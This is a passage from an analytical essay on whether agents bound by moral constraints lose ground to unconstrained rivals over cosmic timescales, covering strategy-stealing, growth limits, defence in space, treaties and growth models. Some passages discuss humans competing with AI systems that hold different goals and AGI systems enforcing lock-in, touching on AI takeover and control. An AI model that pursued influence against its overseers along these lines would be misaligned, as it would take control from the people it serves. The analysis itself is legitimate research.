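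These rates are only illustrative. Crawford thinks it rather implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster than Christiano's group, and equally implausible that Christiano's group would always spread faster than every fanatical one. He also gives a case in which Christiano's group wins although some rival is always growing faster. Ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time. Each one's brief rapid growth doesn't make up for its longer slow periods, so it averages only 0.92. Christiano's group spreads at a steady 1.5 and overtakes them all.

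Crawford is also unsure which group would have more influence per person. People with Christiano's values may reason better and be more willing to cooperate, but fanatics are more likely to seize power ruthlessly, violate moral constraints and silence dissent. Fanaticism has often spread quickly in periods of fear and instability. He concludes only that nobody should be confident that fanatics will lose.

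Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, finds it plausible that altruism will survive for the reasons Christiano gives, but doubts it will become more than a minority value. Corporations, states and wealthy egoists can be highly strategic without caring about the next million years, and he doesn't see how a longer planning horizon would help altruists displace them. Rich egoists will invest in advanced AI too. If they expect to live for billions of years, they may also care as much about the distant future as any altruist does.

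Tomasik expects selection to remove much of today's compassion, because it rests on emotions that happen to exist. Cooperation between powerful agents will probably persist because both sides gain from it, but animals and other powerless beings can offer little in return. He distrusts theoretical arguments for any dramatic change and starts by assuming that altruists and egoists will have roughly the same relative influence as they do among today's elites. This forecast is less hopeful than Christiano's but still far from one in which a small handicap leaves altruists with almost nothing.

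Christiano expected that a mixture of humanity's long-term values, after successful bargaining, would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, judged by his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. He called this modest, but it would mean losing nine-tenths of what could have been achieved, which is modest only compared with losing nearly all of it.

### Copying a rival's strategy

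Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies similar reasoning to competition between people and AI systems with different goals. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of "flexible influence". Its holder can use this influence for any purpose and can postpone choosing one, just as the Eudaimonians postpone happiness.

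The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some symmetric games an extra move never hurts, and this rules out a winning strategy for the second player. If one existed, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. Christiano applies the idea more loosely, treating the contest for influence as a roughly symmetric game between agents with equal resources.

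He then lists eleven ways the assumption might fail. AI systems and institutions may be easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. Humans also have to stay alive, stay sane and keep in touch with the rest of the world while they compete, and some values may need living humans to work out what to do with the resources at the end. Manipulation may promote some values more effectively than others.

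The symmetry can also fail because the contest isn't zero-sum. An agent might threaten to destroy everything unless others give way, or want its rivals to have less. A small group may contribute little to preventing extinction and leave most of that work to larger groups. Finally, people care about many things besides gaining long-term influence. Refusing a profitable act on principle fits this last exception best.

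Wei Dai noticed in a comment on the post that Christiano was counting only people's preferences about the long term. Agents who care more about the long term could then have a one-time advantage, but Christiano thought this would not change the basic dynamics. Dai objected that even a one-time disadvantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value.

Suppose people and a rival AI system start with equal resources, but people devote only a tenth of theirs to the long-run future while the rival devotes everything. The odds fall from 1 to 0.1, and people's share falls from 50% to 9%. Copying every strategy the rival uses from then on can prevent further losses, but it leaves people's share at 9%.

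Christiano replied that he shared the concern and was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time. He thought his list should probably include this. Dai also asked how people could copy a strategy that was too complex for them to understand. An AI assistant might copy it for them, but if it also respected their mistakes, it could lose to a system that simply pursued its goal. Christiano answered that people can want an assistant to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control without knowing which resources will prove useful.

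Dai thought "assumption" was a misleading word in "strategy-stealing assumption", because people would have to work to make it true. Christiano explained that he meant it as a premise for other arguments, and said he would welcome a better name for the goal of making it true. So the assumption is not a forecast that good values will keep their share.

### Constraints on means

An agent can postpone happiness until after the race, but it can't postpone a refusal to deceive or exploit others. Shulman's estimate of a trillionth covers only the handicap from carrying instructions, and obeying them during the race could be a much larger handicap. Suppose a probe spends 1,000 years on each hop between stars, and its principles require it to spend another year looking for native life before it takes a planet apart. It would be about 0.1% slower than a rival that doesn't look. That handicap is a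 billion times Shulman's figure, and over 10 billion light-years it would leave the probe about 10 million light-years behind. The probe might avoid most of the delay by building its first copies from lifeless asteroids while it searched. The size of the handicap therefore depends on how good the permitted alternatives are.

Christiano's assumption allows an agent to replace forbidden methods with permitted ones, because it requires only an analogous strategy, not an identical one. A firm that won't lie to win a contract might offer a warranty instead. If the warranty works almost as well, the firm loses very little by being honest. The handicap is large only if forbidden methods are much better than the best permitted ones and can be used often.

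In the discussion under Shulman's post, a commenter suggested that the probes might suffer, for example if running out of energy felt like starving to death. Shulman answered that even very bad experiences of this kind would hardly change his conclusion, since the probes would devote far fewer resources to such computation than the later population would. This is a good answer for someone who adds up happiness and suffering. But someone who thinks it wrong to create suffering minds as tools, however much good they do, would need to find another design or not send probes.

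Delegating competition to someone else doesn't remove the constraint of moral restraint. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from whatever those values are meant to benefit. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children benefit. Highly competitive AI systems might similarly earn resources for people who couldn't compete themselves. But if the parents forbid the guard to carry a weapon, the guard will be less effective. An AI system that refuses to cheat for its owner has the same disadvantage as an owner who refuses to cheat.

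Caution can put people at a disadvantage even if they accept no absolute prohibitions. Crawford argues that those who share Christiano's values have more reason to hesitate before taking radical or irreversible action, because they care about the scale of the consequences, know they might misjudge them, and suspect they might change their values on reflection. People who care only about the near future may act sooner and still shape what comes later. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

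### How much growth remains

If a constraint slows growth throughout the race, the loss depends on how much growth is left. Karnofsky expects growth of 2% a year to end well before another 10,000 years have passed, as people run out of new scientific insights, innovations and resources.

Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that value could keep growing without more matter, so he tested the idea with an extreme case. In it, the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year, a person can live through an entire year of such seconds, and every atom in the galaxy is a person doing so. Growth of 2% a year would reach even this level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds little more than a century.) He finds it more natural to suppose that people would learn how to arrange matter to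 produce what they value and then approach the limit quickly, though he doesn't claim to have proved that growth must stop.

Energy gives a more concrete measure of the growth that remains. Humanity uses about 2×10^13 watts, and the Sun emits about 4×10^26 watts. To match the Sun's output, energy use would have to grow by a factor of about 2×10^13, or 44 doublings. At 2.3% a year, that would take about 1,350 years, which agrees with a calculation Karnofsky cites that gives a figure within 1,400 years.

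The table applies the proportional-handicap formula, which multiplies the odds by M^(−h), to this expansion. Both agents start with equal resources.

| Proportional handicap | Doublings behind at the end | Final odds | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.97 | 49.2% |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.74 | 42.4% |
| 3% | 1.3 | 0.40 | 28.5% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.05 | 4.5% |

The end of growth keeps the loss modest only if the handicap is small enough. The constrained agent needs a proportional handicap below about 1.3% to finish with a share of at least 40%, and below about 3.6% to finish with at least a quarter. In the example based on Dai's objection, people devote only a tenth of their resources to the long run. This one-time disadvantage reduces the final share as much as a proportional handicap of 7.5% over the whole expansion would.

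We could hardly tell from current economic data whether an agent is on the safe side of these limits. If its rival grows at 3% a year, a proportional handicap of 1% slows the agent by only 0.03 points a year. After 30 years it would be less than 1% smaller than its rival, and ordinary luck could easily hide that gap. Even a 10% handicap, which is ruinous over 44 doublings, would leave it only about 9% smaller after 30 years.

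Faster growth protects the constrained agent's share only if the handicap is absolute, meaning that it takes a fixed number of percentage points off annual growth. Suppose the constraint lowers the agent's growth rate by 0.1 percentage points throughout. If the rival grows at 3% a year, it takes about 1,040 years to reach the Sun's output, and the constrained agent ends with about 27%. If the rival's resources double every year, that takes only 44 years, and the constrained agent keeps about 49%. Karnofsky takes such rapid growth seriously, especially if people develop digital minds or sufficiently advanced AI.

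Fast growth would be much harder on an agent whose principles require it to pause. Suppose the agent starts at the same size as its rival, stops expanding for ten years to reflect, and then grows as fast as the rival. At 3% growth a year, the pause leaves it about a quarter smaller than the rival, with a 43% share. If the rival doubles every year, the same pause puts the agent ten doublings behind and leaves it with about 0.1%. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this problem by reflecting after they expand, but an agent that needs to reflect before deciding whether to expand can't do that.

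Forty-four doublings is also too low if civilisation collapses and recovers, because a proportional handicap applies to the regrowth too. Karnofsky notes that more than 82 further centuries of growth at today's rate would be possible only if they were interrupted by many centuries of decline. If a disaster cut everyone's resources a thousandfold, regaining the old level would take another ten doublings. With a handicap of 1%, ten such disasters would roughly halve the constrained agent's odds, even if each disaster hit both agents equally.

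Once people are using all the Sun's energy, they can't keep doubling their use at the same pace for long. At the rate in the energy calculation, going from the Sun's output to that of every star in the galaxy would take another 1,100 years, but the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and settlers can't travel faster than light. An agent's gains then depend less on how much it reinvests and more on how fast its settlers travel.

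## The case that secure holdings fix each agent's share

Slower settlers reach fewer stars, but they may be able to keep the ones they reach. If conquering a star system takes more resources than the system is worth, rivals have no reason to attack its owner. Once every obtainable resource has an owner this secure, each agent's share is permanent. An agent that expanded slightly more slowly than its rival may have a smaller share as a result, but it stops falling further behind.

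Owners could be secure because attackers usually lose, or because powerful parties have made an agreement that nobody can break. These parties might also agree on who will own what before anyone sets out, so that ownership doesn't depend on speed.

### Defence

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that widespread settlement of space could make defence dominance permanent, so that even weak owners could hold out against strong attackers. The groups that first acquired star systems could then keep them indefinitely. They might trade some or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

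MacAskill admits that every past period of defence dominance has ended. Castles and trenches protected defenders until attackers developed something that overcame them. But he expects the supply of new weapons to run out when civilisation reaches technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered nearly everything it could. If defenders have the advantage then, no later invention will take it away. By the same reasoning, an advantage for attackers would also be permanent, and this reasoning gives no grounds for predicting which side will have it.

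The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who put about 80% on defence dominance gave no calculation. The expected loss of 20% roughly assumes that locusts take everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defenders, and their confidence surprises him. Assadi's island hunter-gatherers are a reason to share his surprise, because the sea protected them only until farming peoples had ships.

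Even a strong defence against conquest would not protect owners from vacuum decay, a possibility the same commenter raised. In this hypothetical process, a bubble of more stable vacuum spreads at close to the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. If an agent with few resources could set it off, the others would need to police all of settled space. The decay itself would leave nothing for a rival to own, but an agent who credibly threatened to cause it might get others to hand over their resources.

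Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines threats of this kind. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. His defences don't help him, because she never has to cross his border. Forethought warns that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make such threats, and could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. If each threat took 1% of what an agent had left, 69 of them would halve its holdings. The agent could refuse every demand, and rivals who believed it would do so would have little reason to threaten it. But if some rivals didn't believe it, it would have to let some threats go ahead, which may be hardest for the agents who care most about the victims.

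### Agreements that enforce themselves

A treaty could forbid both conquest and extortion, if the parties could rely on it for long enough. Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he calls his treatment of this idea "pretty hand-wavy" and says it rests partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), and MacAskill gives a short version of it.

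MacAskill begins with a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It puts this system in charge, or builds all its military and police machines so that they obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the enforcing systems learn and change, it periodically reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. Forethought compares this check to asking Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret them.

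Two rivals could use the same method to enforce a treaty, but each would need to verify that all the other's military and law-enforcement systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if people learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal structure. Assadi's example of inspection software with a hidden flaw shows what could go wrong if they could do this only imperfectly.

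If the method works, the enforcing system could keep its goals indefinitely, as Assadi also argued. MacAskill expects advanced technology to add to this stability by giving rulers better forecasts, fewer accidents and more ways to prevent rebellion. This stability doesn't have to favour moral agents, because a treaty that fixes shares protects scrupulous and ruthless owners equally. A ruthless government could also use the same machines to keep what it has stolen.

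MacAskill doesn't think the first arrangement has to be permanent. A government that can very probably hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At this pace, 27 steps would cover more than a billion years. However, the chance of success has to rise with each step. If it stayed at 90%, the government would have only a 6% chance of completing all 27 steps. If it stayed at 99%, the chance would be 76%. If the risk of failure began at 10% and halved with each step, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. The argument therefore depends on the risk of failure falling fast enough, which is harder to establish than that a government could entrench itself for a decade.

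### Dividing space before the race

An agreement made early enough could spare the constrained agent most of its losses, because the agent would have had little time to fall behind. Forethought mentions several ways to allocate star systems. The fastest settlers get the most under "finders keepers", and the richest bidders get the most in an auction. An authority might instead divide the systems according to some principle, though it could choose a bad principle.

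A slow agent's share depends heavily on which of these rules applies. Suppose the agent has half of all wealth today and an absolute handicap of 0.1 percentage points a year. It would still have 47.5% of the money in an auction held a century from now, but almost nothing to bid in one held after 10,000 years. Under "finders keepers", wealth would help the agent only to the extent that the agent could use it to buy speed.

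The time for such a division may be short. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could power small spacecraft, traveling at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in the same Forethought series, warns that even earlier, a country or company that briefly led in technology could seize unowned resources within the solar system, perhaps gaining a billion times the energy that sunlight delivers to Earth. It could then outgrow everyone else without attacking them. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guessed that one actor could gain a decisive lead even before leaving Earth, because so much growth is possible here. By the time space became worth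 dividing, nobody might need to bargain with the constrained agent.

As Forethought notes, the outcome of bargaining depends on what each party would get without an agreement. So even early on, a rival that expects to win the race will not accept an even split just because both sides are equally rich. Suppose both sides expect a race to burn half of all resources and leave the rival with 90% of the remainder. By racing, the rival would get 45% of the original total and the constrained agent 5%. The rival should then accept any treaty that gives it more than 45%, so the constrained agent could end up with anything between 5% and 55%. If the race would burn only 1% of resources, avoiding it would save far less, and the constrained agent could get at most about 11%.

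An early treaty can protect a slow agent well when racing is wasteful and its rival dislikes waste. It protects the agent poorly when racing wastes little, or when the rival is a locust that enjoys the waste. A rival that doesn't foresee its own advantage might also accept terms that are generous to the slow agent.

Differences in values can make a division easier. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. This works only because the majority has little use for more space. If both groups always want more resources for incompatible purposes, trade adds much less and each side's share matters more.

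A permanent division also has a disadvantage if people may still be wrong about what matters. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests preventing premature allocation of resources in space and adding clauses to major treaties that require the parties to renew them. These precautions would keep early mistakes from becoming permanent, but each renewal would give a rival that had grown faster a chance to demand a larger share.

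### When owners sometimes lose

Few owners are perfectly secure, so suppose war, accident, confiscation or neglect frees a fraction d of all claimed resources each year. An owner then keeps a given resource for 1/d years on average. The two agents compete for whatever comes free, and each gets a portion in proportion to its current size and its expansion rate. The constrained agent expands a fraction h more slowly.

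Let s be the constrained agent's share. When it competes for free resources, its weight is (1 − h)s and its rival's is 1 − s, which add up to 1 − hs. Its share therefore changes as follows:

change in s per year = −d × s + d × (1 − h)s ÷ (1 − hs)

The odds then shrink at a rate of hd ÷ (1 − hs). This rate is almost exactly hd when h is small, and it approaches hd as the rival comes to own nearly everything. Turnover converts a proportional handicap into an absolute one. With an h of 1% and an average tenure of 100 years, the absolute handicap is 0.01 percentage points a year, and the odds fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10,000 years. An agent that began with half of everything would have 27% after 10,000 years and about 0.005% after 100,000. With no turnover, d is zero and the shares stay fixed.

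The table gives the average tenure that the constrained agent needs in order to keep at least 40% of all resources if it starts with half.

| Length of competition | h = 0.1% | h = 1% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 25 years | 250 years | 2,600 years |
| 1 million years | 2,500 years | 25,000 years | 260,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 2.5 million years | 25 million years | 260 million years |

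These figures assume a constant rate of turnover, and they fall a great deal if property becomes safer over time. Suppose the average tenure starts at ten years and doubles at each step of MacAskill's sequence, so that it always equals the length of the current step. In a billion years, owners would then lose and reclaim resources equal to the whole stock only about 27 times. With an h of 1%, the constrained agent would still have 43%. Its share would still tend to zero as turnovers accumulated, but each turnover would take twice as long as the one before.

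Speed also matters only if it decides who gets the free resources. If a treaty returned stolen systems to their former owners, or neighbours took over whatever lay next to them, a slower agent would lose little or nothing from turnover.

Unequal security is more dangerous to the constrained agent than slow expansion. If it loses its holdings at a higher rate than its rival, the whole difference between the two rates adds to its handicap, without being multiplied by h. Suppose the rival's average tenure is 100 years, and the constrained agent loses its holdings 10% more often because it refuses to use certain weapons or to strike first. With an h of 1%, its odds then fall by a factor of e about every 900 years instead of every 10,000. If instead neighbours defend the constrained agent because it keeps its promises, and it loses its holdings 10% less often than its rival, its share will grow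 despite its slower expansion.

### The historical record

Over 10,000 years, an agent with an h of 1% needs an average tenure of about 250 years, and some owners have lasted longer. Merton College, Oxford, has existed since 1264, and Glastonbury Abbey held land in Somerset for about eight centuries before Henry VIII's government closed it in 1539, along with the rest of England's monasteries. But the French National Assembly took over the Church's property in 1789, and owners of Russian land and shares lost them after the 1917 revolution. Old institutions are also a biased sample, because the ones that lost everything early are easy to forget.

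In these confiscations, governments chose whom to take property from. The monasteries lost their land because they could not resist their own king, not because the crown was expanding faster than they were. This fits the case of unequal security much better than that of random turnover, so an average tenure for all property could badly mislead an agent whose values make it an easy target.

Historical evidence is not much help with the longer periods in the table. Suppose a historian found 1,000 estates that had each lasted 500 years without a single loss. If losses were independent, this would be good evidence, at the 95% level, for an average tenure of more than about 170,000 years. An agent with an h of 1% needs an average tenure of 25 million years to keep 40% for a billion years. Real losses also tend to cluster, so the evidence would be much weaker than it would be from 1,000 independent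 cases. Anyone who expects property in space to be that secure has to rely on physics and engineering, since no record of human ownership could support the claim.

### When growth makes fighting pay

The argument from secure holdings also assumes that owners won't keep spending resources on trying to take each other's. Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, model two agents who share a pie of size π. In each round, each agent either adds a fixed amount, ω, to the pie or fights to take a fixed slice, κ, from the other. If both fight, neither gains anything. Each agent's payoff is her share multiplied by π.

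An agent with share s who looks only at the present round compares her part of the added growth with what she could seize. She fights if

κ × (π + ω) > s × ω

Growth adds the same amount each time, but a given share of a larger total is worth more, so an agent eventually gains more from fighting than from growth. An agent with a small share reaches this point sooner, because she gets less of any growth.

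For example, let each contribution add 1 unit to the pie and each successful attack transfer a sixteenth of the pie to the attacker. One agent starts with three-quarters of a pie of 1.5 units. Both agents contribute in the first round. Then the smaller one starts to fight, while the larger one keeps contributing because it still does better by enlarging the pie. After four rounds of this, they have equal shares of a pie of 7.5 units. From then on both fight, so the pie stops growing and their shares stay equal.

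Delgado-Vega and Lee show that patience does not prevent this in their model, even though each agent could threaten to stop cooperating if the other attacked. An agent who seizes a slice can defend it from then on, so the worst punishment still leaves her with what she took. As the pie grows, that slice becomes worth more than all the future growth she gives up. Both agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the last round before fighting begins, and the same reasoning applies to the round before that. Cooperation therefore ends at exactly the same point as it would between short-sighted agents.

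In this model, secure holdings help cause the conflict because they protect stolen resources as well as honestly acquired ones. If the constrained agent is willing and able to fight back, both sides waste effort and growth suffers, but the agent keeps its share forever. This outcome doesn't support the forecast that the constrained agent ends up with almost nothing.

The stalemate depends on both agents being equally good at fighting. If the constrained agent in the example refuses on principle to fight and keeps enlarging the pie, its rival takes a sixteenth of the pie each round and owns all of it after eight rounds. If the constrained agent does fight, but moves only 99% as much of the pie per round as its rival, its steady losses leave it with nothing after 800 rounds. Slower compound growth would shrink its share but never reduce it to zero.

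Some historical evidence fits the basic mechanism, in which growth gives way to rivalry. American cigarette advertising between 1914 and 1940 mostly enlarged the market for every producer, but by the 1960s producers were using it to take customers from one another. Delgado-Vega and Lee also cite research on protest groups, which tend to split into factions when money and members are plentiful. In neither case can the participants easily take everything from one another, so the examples illustrate the turn to rivalry better than its effect on shares.

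The most important assumption is that growth adds a fixed amount each round. Delgado-Vega and Lee acknowledge that agents may be able to keep cooperating if the pie grows exponentially and fast enough. For agents who look one round ahead, if each has half the pie and can enlarge it by 3% a year, an attack is worthwhile only if it would gain more than about 1.5 percentage points of the total. If each can enlarge it by only 0.1%, the attack needs to gain only more than 0.05 points. When growth stops, any successful attack is worthwhile unless it has drawbacks that the model leaves out. The end of growth therefore limits how far a slower agent falls behind, but it gives that agent's rivals more reason to attack.

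Security would have to improve as wealth grows for the peace to last. In one extension of the model, the share of wealth that an attacker can take shrinks as total wealth grows. Growth still ends in conflict if that share shrinks only inversely with the square root of total wealth, because the amount an attacker can take keeps growing. Delgado-Vega and Lee conclude that, without exponential growth, lasting cooperation requires institutions that quickly tighten the limits on what anyone can seize. They also find that conflict can be avoided if it destroys enough, because even a successful attacker then has reason to fear it.

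Interstellar distances might provide this kind of protection if an attacker could take only a few systems at a time, however many its victim owned. Each seizure would be small compared with either side's total holdings, and a long voyage might use more resources than the attacker gained. But a weapon that worked equally well against every system would remove the protection, leaving the constrained agent to depend on its treaties or its willingness to fight back.

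## Whether the handicap keeps slowing growth or is paid once

Distance and treaties can stop an agent's loss from increasing, but how much it has lost by then depends on how its restraint affects growth. A company that refuses to buy machines made with forced labour might pay 1% more for its equipment. It could end up slightly smaller than its rivals and then grow as fast as they do, or it could grow more slowly every year. The two simplest models of long-run growth predict different outcomes.

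### The same cost in two models

Robert Solow's model, published in 1956, assumes that capital has diminishing returns. A workshop's first machine adds a lot to output and its hundredth adds little, because the same few workers have to run them all. For a given workforce and technology, output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of capital and α is capital's share of income, about a third in most modern economies. Each year the agent turns a fraction s of its output into new capital, and some of its old capital wears out. As machines accumulate, replacing them takes up more of the new investment, until capital grows only as fast as technology and the workforce allow. Output then follows a path proportional to

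s^(α/(1 − α))

Paying 1% more for machines has almost the same effect as saving 1% less, for example 19.8% of output instead of 20%. If α is one third, the exponent α/(1 − α) is one half and output ends up 0.5% lower. If α is 0.9, the exponent is 9 and output ends up about 9% lower. In both cases the agent eventually grows as fast as its rival again.

In the AK model, output is a constant, A, multiplied by capital, so the millionth machine adds as much output as the first. In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain that such an economy grows at the rate sA, where s is the share of output invested, if capital doesn't wear out. Investing 1% less therefore lowers the growth rate permanently.

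The table compares the two models when 5% of machines wear out each year and the rival grows at 2%. The rival therefore has to invest 7% of its capital stock every year. The constrained agent starts at the same size, but its investment buys 1% less.

| Model | Output gap after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Share after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solow, α = 1/3 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.9% |
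| Solow, α = 0.9 | 4.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 47.7% |
| Solow, α = 0.95 | 5.5% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 45.2% |
| AK | 6.8% | 50.3% | 99.9% | 0.09% |

After a century, the AK agent is only slightly worse off than the Solow agents with a high capital share. When α is 0.9, half of the eventual gap takes about a hundred years to open. An observer watching for a few generations would see the handicapped agent fall slowly behind in either model, and couldn't easily tell whether the decline would stop.

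The 1% surcharge also reduces the AK agent's growth rate by more than 1%. Growth falls from 2% to 1.93% a year, a proportional handicap of 3.5%, because most of the agent's investment only replaces worn-out machines. If this handicap lasted until energy use matched the Sun's output, the agent would finish with about a quarter of all resources, compared with 42% if the proportional handicap were 1%. Replacement matters less when growth is much faster. If the rival invests 70% of its capital stock each year and grows at 65%, the surcharge lowers the constrained agent's growth rate by only about 1.1%.

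The models also differ on one-off sacrifices. In Solow's model, an agent that gives away a tenth of its capital eventually returns to the path it was on, because its remaining machines are more productive. In the AK model, it stays a tenth smaller forever than it would have been.

In Solow's model, an agent whose restraint slows its technological progress keeps falling further behind, unless it can copy its rival's technology. Diminishing returns limit how far extra machines can raise output, but output can keep growing as technology improves.

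### Machines that build machines

At present, capital and labour need each other. An economy that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, which is why capital has diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek argue that AI could remove this bottleneck if it allowed machines to do all the work in production. In the simplest case output becomes

Y = AK + BL

where L is human labour and B is its productivity. A is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines multiply, the human contribution becomes a negligible part of the total, and the economy behaves like the AK model. If A also improves, growth accelerates. The machines might double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

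Output may not keep growing even if robots can replace workers in most jobs. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which one unit of robot work must also be able to produce more than one further unit of robot work. If it can't, the need for human labour in making robots puts a ceiling on output. The surcharge on machines would then lower an agent's level of output without lowering its long-run growth.

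Automation could still come without a sudden technical breakthrough. If robots can do every job at some price, and wages keep rising, robots will eventually be worth buying. In a model by Hanson that the same review describes, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheap enough to compete with human workers.

Natural resources could bring diminishing returns back. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5%. If it stayed at 5% after full automation, capital's share would rise from about 33% to 95%, and Solow's model would apply again. In the table, this is the case in which the constrained agent ends up 17% behind, which is a modest loss but much larger than today's economy would produce.

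However, a capital share of 95% greatly magnifies any difference in technological progress. In this model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by 1 − α, where α is the capital share. Growth exceeds technological progress because some of the extra output from better technology is invested in capital, which raises output further. The multiplier is 1.5 when α is one third and 20 when α is 0.95. A constraint that slows an agent's technological progress by 0.01 percentage points a year would therefore lower its long-run growth by 0.015 points before automation and by 0.2 points afterwards.

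Resources might also limit production more strictly, so that extra machines add almost nothing without more land or energy. An agent with slightly fewer machines than its rival would then produce nearly as much from the same resources. This helps an agent that accumulates machines more slowly only if it already owns its share of the resources when production reaches the limit.

In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek found no sign of the shift in economic data. Capital and labour still complemented each other, and growth was not accelerating. They add that these data may give little warning if automated research sets off the shift.

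### Copying

An agent doesn't have to discover everything that it uses. If it falls behind in technology, it can learn from its rival, and it has more to learn the further behind it is. Let the handicap slow the agent's own progress by c points a year, and let copying close a fraction φ of the remaining gap each year. If x is the gap in logarithms, then

dx/dt = c − φx

Even if the growth handicap is permanent, any steady rate of copying eventually stops the agent from falling further behind. The log gap levels off at c/φ, the handicap divided by the copying rate, so slow copying leaves a large gap. With a handicap of 0.1 percentage points a year and copying at 2% a year, the agent ends up about 5% behind and keeps 48.8% of the total. With copying at only 0.1% a year, it ends up 63% behind and keeps 27%.

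Countries have caught up in this way. Forethought points to Japan and China, which grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies. A more recent example is the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved American companies' training methods.

An agent that refuses to run cruel experiments may still be willing to copy what others learn from them, in which case its refusal delays it only slightly. Copying won't help if the agent objects to using the results or to the technology itself.

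### Better prices for the slower grower

Trade can stop a growth gap from compounding even if slower countries copy nothing from faster ones. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, model a world of AK economies in which each country makes different goods. A country that accumulates capital faster exports more of its goods, which lowers their price and the return on its capital, so it has less reason to keep accumulating. It also buys more from slower countries, which raises the price of their goods and the return on their capital. In the long run every country grows at the same rate, and countries that invest less are poorer by a fixed proportion.

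Acemoglu and Ventura estimate from cross-country data that, other things being equal, when a country grows one percentage point faster, its export prices fall by about 0.6 points a year relative to its import prices. With this estimate in their equations, a constraint that makes investment 1% less productive permanently lowers income by about 5% if exports are 30% of income, and by about 80% if exports are only 1%. Acemoglu and Ventura stress that even a small amount of trade equalises growth rates. This is true in the model, but with so little trade the constrained country would be left with a small share of the income.

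This protection depends on each side wanting something that only the other can make. If two agents produce the same goods, or want only raw energy, the slower-growing one can't raise its prices as its share of the economy shrinks. Settlers around different stars might trade designs and works of art, but decades-long voyages would make most physical goods too expensive to ship.

The model also leaves out trade in assets. A fast-growing agent facing falling returns at home would want to invest abroad, and the slower agent's factories would be an obvious choice. Production in the slower agent's territory could then keep pace while ownership gradually passed to the faster agent.

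### What the record of countries can detect

If growth handicaps often lasted, countries with different policies should have drifted steadily apart. Acemoglu and Ventura report that the spread of incomes across countries changed little between 1960 and 1990. The standard deviation of the logarithm of income per worker rose only from 0.96 to 1.06, and among the rich countries of the OECD it fell from 0.53 to 0.30. But in the century before 1960, the gaps between countries had widened considerably.

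A small handicap is hard to detect in thirty years. If countries' growth rates had differed permanently, with a standard deviation of one percentage point a year, and the richest countries had also grown fastest, the spread of incomes would have risen to 1.26, which didn't happen. If the same differences in growth had been scattered at random among rich and poor countries, the spread would have risen only to about 1.01, less than it actually did. The data therefore count against large gaps that always favour the rich, but are consistent with many other permanent differences. A handicap of 0.1 points a year would have made a country only 3% poorer by 1990, far too little to notice when some countries were more than 30 times as rich as others.

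The OECD figures are better evidence that something pulls similar economies together. A fall from 0.53 to 0.30 over 30 years means that the typical gap shrank by about 1.9% a year. If a constrained agent's gap closed at that rate, a handicap of 0.1 percentage points a year would leave it about 5% behind. This estimate may be too optimistic, because countries tend to join the OECD when they are doing well, so the group includes few that failed to catch up.

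Britain's history shows that a modest growth gap can last for centuries and then reverse. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and it is now about 3%. During the rise, Britain outgrew the rest of the world by about half a percentage point a year on average. Shares can also move much faster. RealClearWorld's *The Resurgence of the Rest* (2021) reports that developing countries' share of world output rose from 17% to 35% between 2000 and the early 2010s, although shares like these can depend heavily on exchange rates.

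None of these comparisons isolates the effect of moral restraint. Countries differ in geography, education, wars and many other things, and those that observe more moral constraints may also have better courts and less corruption. The record shows that economic gaps sometimes close on their own, but not whether a gap caused by moral restraint would.

### The advantage of being rare

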